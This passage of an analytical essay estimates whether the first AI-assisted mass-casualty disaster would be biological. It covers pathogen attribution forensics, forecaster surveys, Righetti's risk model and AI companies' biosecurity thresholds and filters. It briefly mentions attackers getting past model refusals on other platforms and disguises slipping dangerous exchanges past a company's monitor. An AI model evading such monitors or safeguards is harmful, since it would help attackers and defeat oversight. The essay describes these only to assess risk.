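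An AI-assisted release of a contagious pathogen would probably look more like COVID-19 than the anthrax letters. There might be no envelope or note, and the first patient to see a doctor might live far from where the attacker released the virus. A government could also plant evidence against somebody else, a danger the Belfer Center raises in connection with hybrid warfare.

No international body has much practice at tracing an outbreak to an attacker. Since 1987, the United Nations has had a procedure for investigating the alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, but it has never been used for a biological event. *Advancing Thinking on Evidence for Biological Event Investigations*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation, concludes that there are still no investigations of this kind that countries trust.

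### What genetic evidence can show

Microbial forensics uses laboratory science to work out where a microbe came from. Its basic method is comparing samples. Microbes pick up small genetic changes as they multiply, so a close match between a patient's sample and a laboratory's stock suggests a recent link. Scientists used this kind of comparison to recognise the 1977 influenza as a strain from decades earlier.

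Tracing a virus to a place still doesn't identify who released it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) lists Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak among cases whose origins investigators have struggled to determine. They traced the virus to the Pirbright site, but more than one organisation there worked with the same strain.

If somebody has altered a microbe's genes, the changes may give investigators more evidence of where it came from. Laboratories tend to use certain standard pieces of DNA and certain ways of joining them, and some deliberately add a "watermark" to identify their work. Genetic-engineering attribution uses software trained on known examples to predict which laboratory made a new sequence. In a 2020 competition, the best system identified the right laboratory 81.9% of the time.

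The test behind that figure was much easier than a real investigation would be. The sequences were plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use as tools, and the software could choose only among laboratories whose work was in its training data. The Belfer Center points out that laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the public collections, and that a useful system would need 10 to 100 times as much data. If there were a 30% chance that the culprit's laboratory was in the database, a system with the same accuracy would name the right laboratory only about 25% of the time, and if it always named one, about three in four of its accusations would be false.

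AI could make it harder or easier to trace an engineered agent to the laboratory that made it. A sequence designed by a model might carry patterns typical of the model instead of any laboratory, and nobody yet knows how well existing methods would work on a fully AI-generated agent. But searching for such patterns also depends on AI. PlasmidGPT, a model that researchers described in 2026, was trained on more than 153,000 engineered plasmids and can both recognise patterns typical of particular laboratories and help design new DNA.

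The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, published *Seeking the Source* on this problem in 2026. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, the commission found that attribution has improved since 2001 but that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack. It also warned that AI can already design novel biological threats and might design agents that escape existing methods of attribution. The claim about current AI needs some care, since the complete viruses that scientists have made from AI designs infect only bacteria. The warning about attribution describes a possibility that nobody has ruled out.

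In its July 2026 brief, *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the commission asks the government to invest in AI for microbial forensics. The problem is also organizational. George (2023), the commission's director, told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that the country had no plan or apparatus for determining how and why biological events begin. Three years later, the Belfer Center found no single federal authority in charge of the procedures for a biological incident. A government research programme had shown that software could match engineered DNA to laboratories, but no agency had turned the software into a working service. During an outbreak, police would also want to preserve samples as evidence, while doctors would want to share them quickly to save lives.

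### What a chat log would prove

If the police catch the attacker and find that he had used a chatbot, the log would contain what he asked, what the model answered and when. That could be excellent evidence that the release was deliberate, but it might be poor evidence of who was typing. Users can hide their location, as those in Anthropic's five cases did, and someone planning a murder has more reason to do so.

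The chat log could not show by itself that AI made a difference. It might prove what an attacker wanted from a model without proving that he got it. Historians face a similar problem with Fort Pitt, where British personnel tried to spread smallpox among Native Americans in 1763. Their letters document the intent, but historians still can't say whether they caused the outbreaks that followed.

Consider three attackers who all release a dangerous pathogen and all leave a log.

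The first attacker asked a model for help and it refused, so he used other sources. His log would look bad if a newspaper published it, even though the model contributed nothing. Investigators would still have to check whether he had asked another model, as the scientists on the covert platform that Anthropic found were able to do.

The second received accurate facts that are in any textbook. AI probably made no difference if he already owned the textbook or had run the same searches. That is less certain if he was impatient and knew little biology, because without AI he might have given up before finding the right page.

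The third had been failing for months. He described the problem to a model, which identified the fault, and his next attempt succeeded. If his notebook shows that he changed his method on the model's advice and that nothing else changed, the evidence is about as strong as it can get, though he might still have solved the problem alone a month later.

We can put rough numbers on these cases. If a person's chance of success is *p*₀ without AI and *p*₁ with it, and AI never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked, then the chance that a successful attack depended on AI is

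(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

| Attacker | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Chance that AI made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Given textbook facts | 5% | 6% | 17% |
| Rescued by the model's advice | 5% | 50% | 90% |

The percentages in the two middle columns are invented. In a real case, experts would have to estimate them from the attacker's training, his earlier attempts, and the results of trials with similar people. The Active Site trial is the best existing source for such estimates, but an attacker who succeeds is unlikely to be an average novice.

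The researchers who reviewed that trial's conversations also had advantages that the police would lack. They had the participants' notebooks, knew the right answers, and could compare people who had AI with people who didn't. The police would have one attacker, perhaps dead or unwilling to talk, and no comparison group. A human adviser, like the alleged handler in the Indian ricin case, would make AI's role even harder to determine.

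If the attacker used an open-weight model, there may be no log of the conversation, because no company has a record of it. Police who seize his computer might find the model's files, but these would show only that he had the model. If the conversations are gone, investigators could identify the attacker beyond doubt and never find out whether AI helped him.

### Missed cases and false alarms

The first AI-assisted biological disaster might therefore not be recognised as one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that investigators recognise a release as man-made, a 50% chance that they then find the culprit, and a 50% chance that they can then establish AI's role. The chance that all three happen is 15%. These figures are guesses, and the odds would be much better for a poisoning in one restaurant than for a virus that had already spread worldwide, so small attacks will probably be overrepresented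 in official lists of AI-assisted attacks.

The opposite mistake, blaming AI too readily, could happen faster. A journalist might obtain the attacker's chats soon after an attack, years before anyone finished the forensic work. In 2001 people suspected al-Qaeda because it was already on their minds, and next time AI could be the obvious suspect. But as more people use chatbots for everything, an attacker's use of one becomes weaker evidence that AI helped. If nine in ten people in his position would have chatted with a model anyway, we learn almost nothing from the fact that he did. The company would have an interest in calling its chatbot's answers harmless, while anyone suing it would want them to seem decisive.

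These errors don't always cancel out, and even when they do, the list of cases can be wrong. Suppose a decade has ten biological attacks, four of which depend on AI. Investigators recognise two of those four and wrongly blame AI for two of the other six. The official count of four is correct, but half the cases on the list are wrong. In the next decade, eight attacks depend on AI and six don't, but more attackers use open-weight models, so investigators recognise only two of the eight. They again wrongly blame AI for two of the six. The official count is still four, so AI appears no more dangerous than before, although the number of attacks that depend on it has doubled.

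If nobody discovered that an attack had depended on AI, it would be recorded as an ordinary one. Forecasters would then overestimate how often people succeed without AI and underestimate how much AI adds. Wrongly blaming AI for an attack would lead to the opposite errors, and could persuade a government to restrict a model that had made no difference.

Attribution errors are a particular problem for forecasts about the first such disaster, because they can't average out over a single event. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 4% chance of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack by 2030, and that investigators would recognise AI's role half the time. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that an unassisted attack is wrongly attributed to AI. The chance that an "AI-assisted attack" is reported is then about 3%, and one in three such reports would be false. The forecaster should answer 3% if the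 forecast will be scored against news reports, even though their estimate of the danger is 4%.

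## What forecasters estimate

There seems to be no published forecast of whether the first AI disaster to kill at least 100 people will be biological. The closest forecasts estimate either how likely people are to cause a large epidemic, with or without AI, or how likely AI is to cause a disaster of any kind. We need both kinds of estimate to judge the prediction, but they are hard to combine.

### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

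*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, is the best-known survey. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh republished. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

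The median expert said 0.3%. The experts then considered 13 scenarios, in each of which LLMs had reached a stated ability by early 2026. If LLMs could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%. Several other abilities raised it by a similar amount. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Over five years, a constant 0.3% a year adds up to about 1.5%, and 1.5% a year to about 7.3%.

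Most respondents expected that LLMs would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks LLMs had probably also gained a second ability on its list, answering long questions about biological threats well.

The experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. An expert who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% if LLMs pass the test must think LLMs have at most a one-in-five chance of passing it by then, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. A pass would surprise that expert and suggest that AI was improving faster than expected in many other ways, which probably accounts for some of the rise to 1.5%. If the test turned out to be easier for LLMs than the experts had assumed, they would have less reason to raise their estimates.

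Another pair of answers suggests that we shouldn't take the figures too literally. The experts' median estimate was 1.25% for a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That is slightly lower than their estimate for a world in which AI had merely done well on a written test. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but we would expect the first estimate to be much higher, because the ability to make a virus is much closer to an actual attack. The experts may have been reacting to alarming news about AI in general more than to the details of each scenario.

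When the experts assumed that two safeguards were in place, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The first safeguard was that AI companies kept their best models closed and protected them against attempts to get around their restrictions. The second was that major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. However, open-weight models now do about as well as the best closed ones on the virology test, so the first safeguard is not fully in place.

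### How the forecasters did on the laboratory trial

Nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% a year within a useful time. If it is right, the chance of no such epidemic in ten years is 97%, and if the true figure is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Forecasts about the Active Site trial were easier to check. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks.

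| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

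The virologists made the worst predictions mainly because they overestimated the novices' abilities rather than the AI's. Their median forecasts imply that LLMs would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The trial was too small to rule out either increase, but both groups overestimated how many people would succeed with LLMs.

The respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the median was again 0.3%. By the time of this survey, o3 had already matched the virologists, so we would expect a higher median if the earlier 1.5% had been a good guide to how people would react. The two surveys had different mixes of people, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score, but the result is further evidence that the milestone meant less than the first survey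 suggested.

Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about possible results of repeating the study with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. So five times as many successful novices would only about double the estimated risk. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from experts, governments and laboratory accidents, which better coaching for novices would not affect. For example, if novices accounted for 0.1 percentage points of a 0.3% risk, multiplying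 their part by five would raise the total to 0.7%.

The respondents didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the LLM group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory, so it isn't clear whether these predictions are too high or too low.

### How much the forecasters disagree

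In the first round of the follow-up survey, a quarter of the respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed in the second round, after respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Some of the narrowing may have come from the evidence and some from respondents moving towards the group.

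A median hides such disagreement. If five forecasters say 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, their median is 0.3%, but their average is about 1.3%. Someone with no idea which of the five to trust should act on the average, because there is a one-in-five chance that the most worried forecaster is right. But suspecting that extreme answers are usually careless is a good reason to prefer the median.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about such estimates, calls checking them against reality "a key unresolved challenge". Some participants wanted to find out whether LLMs that simulate experts could replace human experts, who are scarce and expensive. Early studies have found that the simulated estimates correlate well with human ones, but an accurate simulation would also reproduce any mistakes the experts make about epidemics.

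### Righetti's model

Righetti built his estimate from separate parts, so readers can see which part they disagree with. His lone attackers and small groups have no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and he counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The calculation has six steps:

1. Count the people who could afford the equipment.
2. Estimate what share of them could make a virus in a working laboratory.
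3. Estimate what share of those would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding the police.
4. Multiply by the share who would try in a given year.
5. Multiply by the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which he puts at 20%.
6. Multiply by the deaths in such an epidemic, which he puts at 2.5 million.

About 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering could afford the equipment. Of those, 1% could make the virus, and a third of that 1% could also complete the other steps, which leaves about 66,000 people. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, there would be 0.002 releases a year, or one every 500 years.

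In his scenario where an AI coaches people through the whole project, the share of these graduates who could make the virus rises from 1% to 11%. He also assumes that twice as many of them would try. Together these changes make a release by somebody in this group 22 times as likely, or about one every 23 years. The next table shows the same calculation for all three of his groups.

| Group | Expected releases a year now | With the AI coach |
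|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| People with science or engineering degrees | 0.002 | 0.044 |
| Everyone else | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| All groups | 0.009 | 0.069 |
| **Yearly chance of an epidemic (20% of the total)** | **about 0.17%** | **about 1.4%** |

Righetti reports somewhat lower chances, 0.15% and 1.0%, because he ran simulations that varied the inputs instead of multiplying his central figures. His 90% ranges are wide: 0.02% to 1.4% without the coach, and 0.15% to 13% with it. The coach raises expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are averages over many possible years, nearly all with no deaths and a few in which the death toll could be in the millions.

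The coach also lowers the share of expected releases that come from biologists with doctorates, from about 70% to less than 20%.

Nearly half of the increase in the chance of an epidemic shown in the table comes from the assumption that twice as many less-trained people would try, rather than from a change in skill. Without that assumption, the chance would rise from 0.17% to about 0.8%.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% and 2,000 expected deaths without the coach, and 0.6% and 8,000 expected deaths with it. The summary on GovAI's website, which seems to describe another version of the report, gives Righetti's estimates as 0.1% and 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The gap between 0.6% and 1.0% is small compared with a range that extends to 13%.

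The rough agreement between Righetti's 0.15% and the survey's 0.3% is only weak confirmation of either estimate, because he set some of his inputs using answers from the same 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. His figure also excludes governments, larger groups and accidents, and he says it might be better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these abilities.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

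Some older forecasts used lower thresholds. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the biological questions.

| Expected events by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by non-state groups that kill at least 1,000 people | 1 | 2 |
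| Attacks by states that kill at least 1,000 people | 1 | 1.4 |
| Laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Attacks by non-state groups that kill at least 100,000 people | 0.038 | 0 |
| Attacks by states that kill at least 100,000 people | 0.15 | 0 |

One attack by a non-state group in 28 years is about 3.6% a year, nearly twice the 1.9% that Laplace's rule gives for attacks killing only 100 people. The 1.9% was probably already too high. Most teams acknowledged that no such attack had ever happened, but they expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. Others replied that governments and terrorists would have little use for a weapon they couldn't aim. No such attack is known to have happened since the tournament, but even at 3.6% a year, there would be an 86% chance of no attack in that time.

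The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no attacks that killed 100,000 people by 2050. Yet in a separate survey after the tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity, compared with 0.8% for the median superforecaster. The two questions covered different periods, and only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each cause, or that they had other causes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. The biorisk experts are also a poor sample of their field, because there were only 14 of them, eight were graduate students, and the tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk.

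A later forecast used a much higher threshold of more than a million deaths in a single year. In October 2024 Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record, estimated a 2.2% chance that biological weapons would kill that many people in any single year over the next ten years, or about 0.2% a year. It gave 2.6% for unintentional biological and chemical causes, but only three people contributed to that estimate, and their answers were 10%, 2% and 0.8%. Like the tournament's superforecasters, the group put the risk from accidents in the same range as the risk from deliberate attacks.

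### Forecasts of AI disasters

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, is the most useful forecast for comparing causes. Participants estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

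Both forecasting groups estimated that, if such an event ever happens, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Including the possibility that it never happens, the experts' estimates work out to roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, or between 3% and 4% a year.

Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon, a category that covers far more than biology, ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This ranking is the best direct evidence against the prediction that the first AI disaster will be biological, but it is not conclusive, because an event could count without killing anyone. A cyberattack that closed the banks for a month might do $100 billion of damage, which is probably part of why cyberattacks ranked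 higher. An accident with a power grid or a military system could more easily kill 100 people and come first.

A larger survey gave more alarming numbers. Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. One category combined cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. The experts estimated a 21% chance that it would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were (Axios, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, 2026), and a 12% chance with realistic efforts to reduce the risk (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale.

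We can't tell how much of the 21% is biological. We also have reason to doubt the whole set of estimates. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The experts may not have meant anything that extreme, since the categories overlap, but the overlap also means we can't treat each number as the chance of a separate disaster.

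Forecasting websites have questions with a threshold of 100 deaths, but they cover a different sort of event from AI-assisted terrorism. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and in early 2025 its forecasters put the chance at 75%. An AI that gave a terrorist accurate advice would not be malfunctioning. A similar series on another site, Manifold, excludes cases in which an AI follows an authorised person's orders, according to *probability of ai caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Even a very high forecast on these questions is therefore almost no evidence about the risk of AI-assisted terrorism.

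### How the questions differ from the prediction

| Forecast | Events that count | Threshold | Must AI be involved? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemics | More than 100,000 deaths | No | 0.3% for 2028 |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Human-caused outbreaks | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | No | 0.2% for 2028 |
| Righetti, with the AI coach | Epidemics caused by up to five people | More than 10,000 deaths | Not in every case | 1.0% a year |
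| Williams, superforecasters | Biological attacks by non-state groups | 1,000 deaths | No | 1 event by 2050 |
| Samotsvety | Biological weapons | More than a million deaths in a year | No | 2.2% in ten years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | AI-driven events of any kind | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Yes | 62% by 2050 |
| Metaculus | AI malfunctions | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Yes | 75% before 2032 |

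The 0.3% figure includes epidemics in which AI played no part, which makes it too high for our purpose. Parry and colleagues explicitly include accidents, but these belong in the prediction only if AI contributed to them. The figure also leaves out biological disasters that kill between 100 and 100,000 people, which makes it too low. It excludes attacks with toxins or anthrax, however many people they kill, because they don't cause epidemics.

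If the risk of an epidemic is 0.3% without a certain AI ability and 1.5% with it, and the whole difference is due to AI, then AI adds 1.2 percentage points. Four out of five epidemics that happen when the ability exists would then depend on AI.

Correcting for the threshold is much harder. The yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological disaster with at least 100 deaths should be higher than the chance of one with 100,000, but we can't work out how much higher from these surveys. The tournament's superforecasters expected about 26 times as many non-state attacks that killed 1,000 people as attacks that killed 100,000. We can't just multiply 1.2% by 26, because an AI that helps people start epidemics needn't make smaller attacks more common by the same factor. The result would be 31% a year, which is far higher than anyone's forecast.

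### Which disaster would come first

Suppose biological AI disasters happen at a constant yearly rate *b*, and all other AI disasters happen independently at a constant yearly rate *o*. The chance that the first one is biological is

*b* / (*b* + *o*)

Because the rates are constant, the next disaster is *b*/*o* times as likely to be biological as not, however long we wait.

If the rate of biological AI disasters (*b*) is 1.5% and the combined rate of all other AI disasters (*o*) is a hypothetical 10%, a biological disaster would come first 13% of the time. It would be more likely than not to come first only if *b* were higher than *o*.

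| Rate of biological AI disasters | All others 1% a year | All others 3% a year | All others 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| 1.5% a year | 60% | 33% | 13% |
| 3.6% a year | 78% | 55% | 26% |

The middle column is close to what the AI experts' 2026 forecasts imply for AI disasters in general. But some of the events they had in mind would do $100 billion of damage and kill few people or none. If that were true of two-thirds of them, the rate of deadly ones would be closer to 1% a year, and the first column would fit better. The top row uses the survey's figure for all human-caused epidemics, and the bottom row uses the tournament's figure for attacks that kill 1,000 people. Both figures include events that don't involve AI, so they could overstate *b*, but their high death thresholds could have the opposite effect.

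Real rates will also change as AI improves. Suppose the rate of biological disasters stays at 0.3% a year for five years, then jumps to 5% because a model can coach novices through the whole process, while the rate of other disasters stays at 3%. A biological disaster would then come first about 54% of the time, compared with 9% if its rate never changed. If the rate of other disasters were 10% a year, a biological disaster would come first only about 21% of the time, because there would be about a 40% chance of another disaster before the better model arrived, and other disasters would still be twice as likely as biological ones afterwards.

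## Why AI companies plan around biology

According to most of the figures above, the first AI disaster to kill many people would not be biological. Yet in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each put unusually strict safeguards on a new model, mainly because it might help somebody make a biological weapon. Neither company predicted that this would happen soon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) places the danger among "low-probability/high-impact" scenarios and adds that the company's staff disagree about how large it is.

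### The thresholds

AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic had one for models that could significantly help people with a basic education in science or engineering obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of rules, AI Safety Level 3. Automatic filters scan what the user types and what the model writes, and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic designed them to stop extended, multi-step help with a weapon, not to hide single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also introduced more than 100 security measures to make the model harder to steal, because a thief could run the model without the filters.

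Two months later OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves that level for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI uses one program to pick out conversations about biology and a second, more capable one to decide whether the user may see the answer. It runs these checks on everything the agent does, bans people who try to use it to make a biological weapon, and may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI also classified GPT-5 as "High" in both fields.

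Google came to a different conclusion about its own model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally too little detail to help an attacker much. In July 2026, Helen King, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, said that Google's models had still not reached the company's critical level (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

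By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, in the system cards (safety reports) it publishes with new models.

| Threshold | What the model could do | The company's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to get or use a CBRN weapon | Not ruled out for Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Treated as reached in 2026 |
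| Anthropic, CB-2 | Give significant help with new ones | Not reached in 2026 |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Treated as reached by ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help | Outside experts rated none of their test conversations with ChatGPT agent as Critical |
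| Google, CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro |

These labels are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools people had in 2021, so it can rate a model "High" even if free rival models offer the same help. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, allows the company to judge a model acceptable to release partly because similar models with few safeguards are already public.

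Google's approach is closer to measuring the difference a release would make. But if every company reasoned this way, each could use the others' models as a reason not to protect its own. Google acknowledges part of this problem when it says some safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Tests often can't establish whether a model is above or below a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI apply the stronger safeguards in these uncertain cases too. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

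Anthropic had some reason for doubt. In one trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet. But in 2024, Anthropic had eight people do basic laboratory work, some with an earlier Claude model, and found no sign that the model helped. Both groups did surprisingly well, which was weak evidence that the skill barrier might be lower than many people thought.

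The evidence about ChatGPT agent was also mixed. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but they also found mistakes that could delay a partly trained person by months. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It acted anyway, arguing that each new model had been only slightly better than the last, and that a series of small improvements could cross the threshold without any one of them looking important.

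Suppose a company puts strong safeguards on a model unless it is 95% confident that the model is below a threshold. If ten models each had a 10% chance of being above the threshold, the company would put strong safeguards on all ten, though on average only one would need them. A precautionary classification is therefore much weaker evidence of danger than a finding that a model has crossed the threshold.

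Even if nobody can prove a powerful model harmless, "cannot rule out" may not apply to every model from now on. Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's CBRN threshold, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Anthropic also said it might remove the extra protections from Claude Opus 4 if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

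Companies are cautious in this way about other dangers too. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had critical hacking abilities.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. In Righetti's model, an AI that could coach novices through the whole project would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.85 percentage points. His estimates imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths in such an epidemic, so the AI would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The table compares this with a hypothetical AI disaster that is much more likely but would kill 500 people.

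| | Added risk of an epidemic | Smaller disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.85% | 10% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1.4 million | 500 |
| Expected deaths a year | About 12,000 | 50 |
| Chance of coming before the other | About 8% | About 92% |

The smaller disaster is more likely to come first, but someone with money to prevent only one of the two should choose the epidemic, unless it would be at least 240 times as hard to prevent. An AI company can therefore think an epidemic is unlikely to be the first AI disaster and still take heavy precautions against one.

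OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A disaster that killed 500 people and injured few others would count as a mass-casualty event but fall below that threshold. Google's threshold explicitly refers to expected harm, although the company warns that its estimates are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

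The estimate of 12,000 expected deaths a year is for an AI coach that probably did not exist in 2025, judging by the Active Site trial. But a company has to decide on safeguards for a new model before anyone can run such a trial with it. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is such a coach, releasing it without safeguards adds about 600 expected deaths a year. That justifies a lot of expense and inconvenience, even though the model is probably not dangerous in this way.

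However, one company's safeguards wouldn't prevent all 600. If nine in ten would-be attackers could switch to an equally good open-weight model, the safeguards would prevent only about 60. The case for strict safeguards is therefore strongest when a company's model is well ahead of any model that people can download. It weakens as open-weight models catch up, which they have already done on the virology test.

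### Other reasons for the focus

Besides expected loss, the criteria for choosing which dangers to track may also explain the focus on biology. OpenAI says it tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and a realistic threat that would be severe. AI must also enable something that older tools did not, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

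A contagious pathogen fits the last criterion, irreversible harm, because switching off an AI model would not stop a virus that is already spreading. OpenAI also prioritizes its biological tests over its chemical ones, on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe. Irreversibility helps explain why biology ranks so high, but not why OpenAI's list also includes hacking, since victims of a cyberattack can often restore their systems.

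Biological misuse is also relatively easy to test and monitor for. A company can ask a model hundreds of hard virology questions and compare its score with that of experts. A shooting requires little specialist knowledge, so there is much less to test. OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months, which would give the company many chances to notice. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each of 100 dangerous exchanges, and those chances were independent, it would catch at least one of them 99% of the time. But a disguise that gets one exchange past the monitor may work for all of them, so the real figure could be much lower.

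The companies' treatment of radiological weapons is some evidence for this explanation. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological risks in a category for further research, where it mentions the difficulty of handling classified information. Yet the radiological plans were the only ones for which Gupta and colleagues confirmed that Amazon's model helped materially. So OpenAI has not simply focused on the weapons for which a study found AI most helpful. Severity could also explain its choice, because a radiological attack would probably kill far fewer people than an epidemic.

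Biological risk can be easy to test but hard to test well. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI admits that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how somebody would make a weapon. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of AI companies' safety reports in which none met a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

Existing laws and expertise probably also led AI companies to focus on biology. Governments had banned biological weapons decades earlier, and biodefence specialists were available to advise the companies. OpenAI wrote test questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens, and used a US government list of the most dangerous agents to help define its Critical level. But the law can't be the main reason, because chemical weapons are covered by a stronger treaty and companies still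 put chemistry second to biology. The specialists may have mattered more, since people who have spent their careers on biological threats are likely to take them seriously.

The Biological Weapons Convention limits how companies can test whether AI helps people make biological weapons. Making the components of a real weapon for such a test would probably violate the treaty, according to Hindustan Times.

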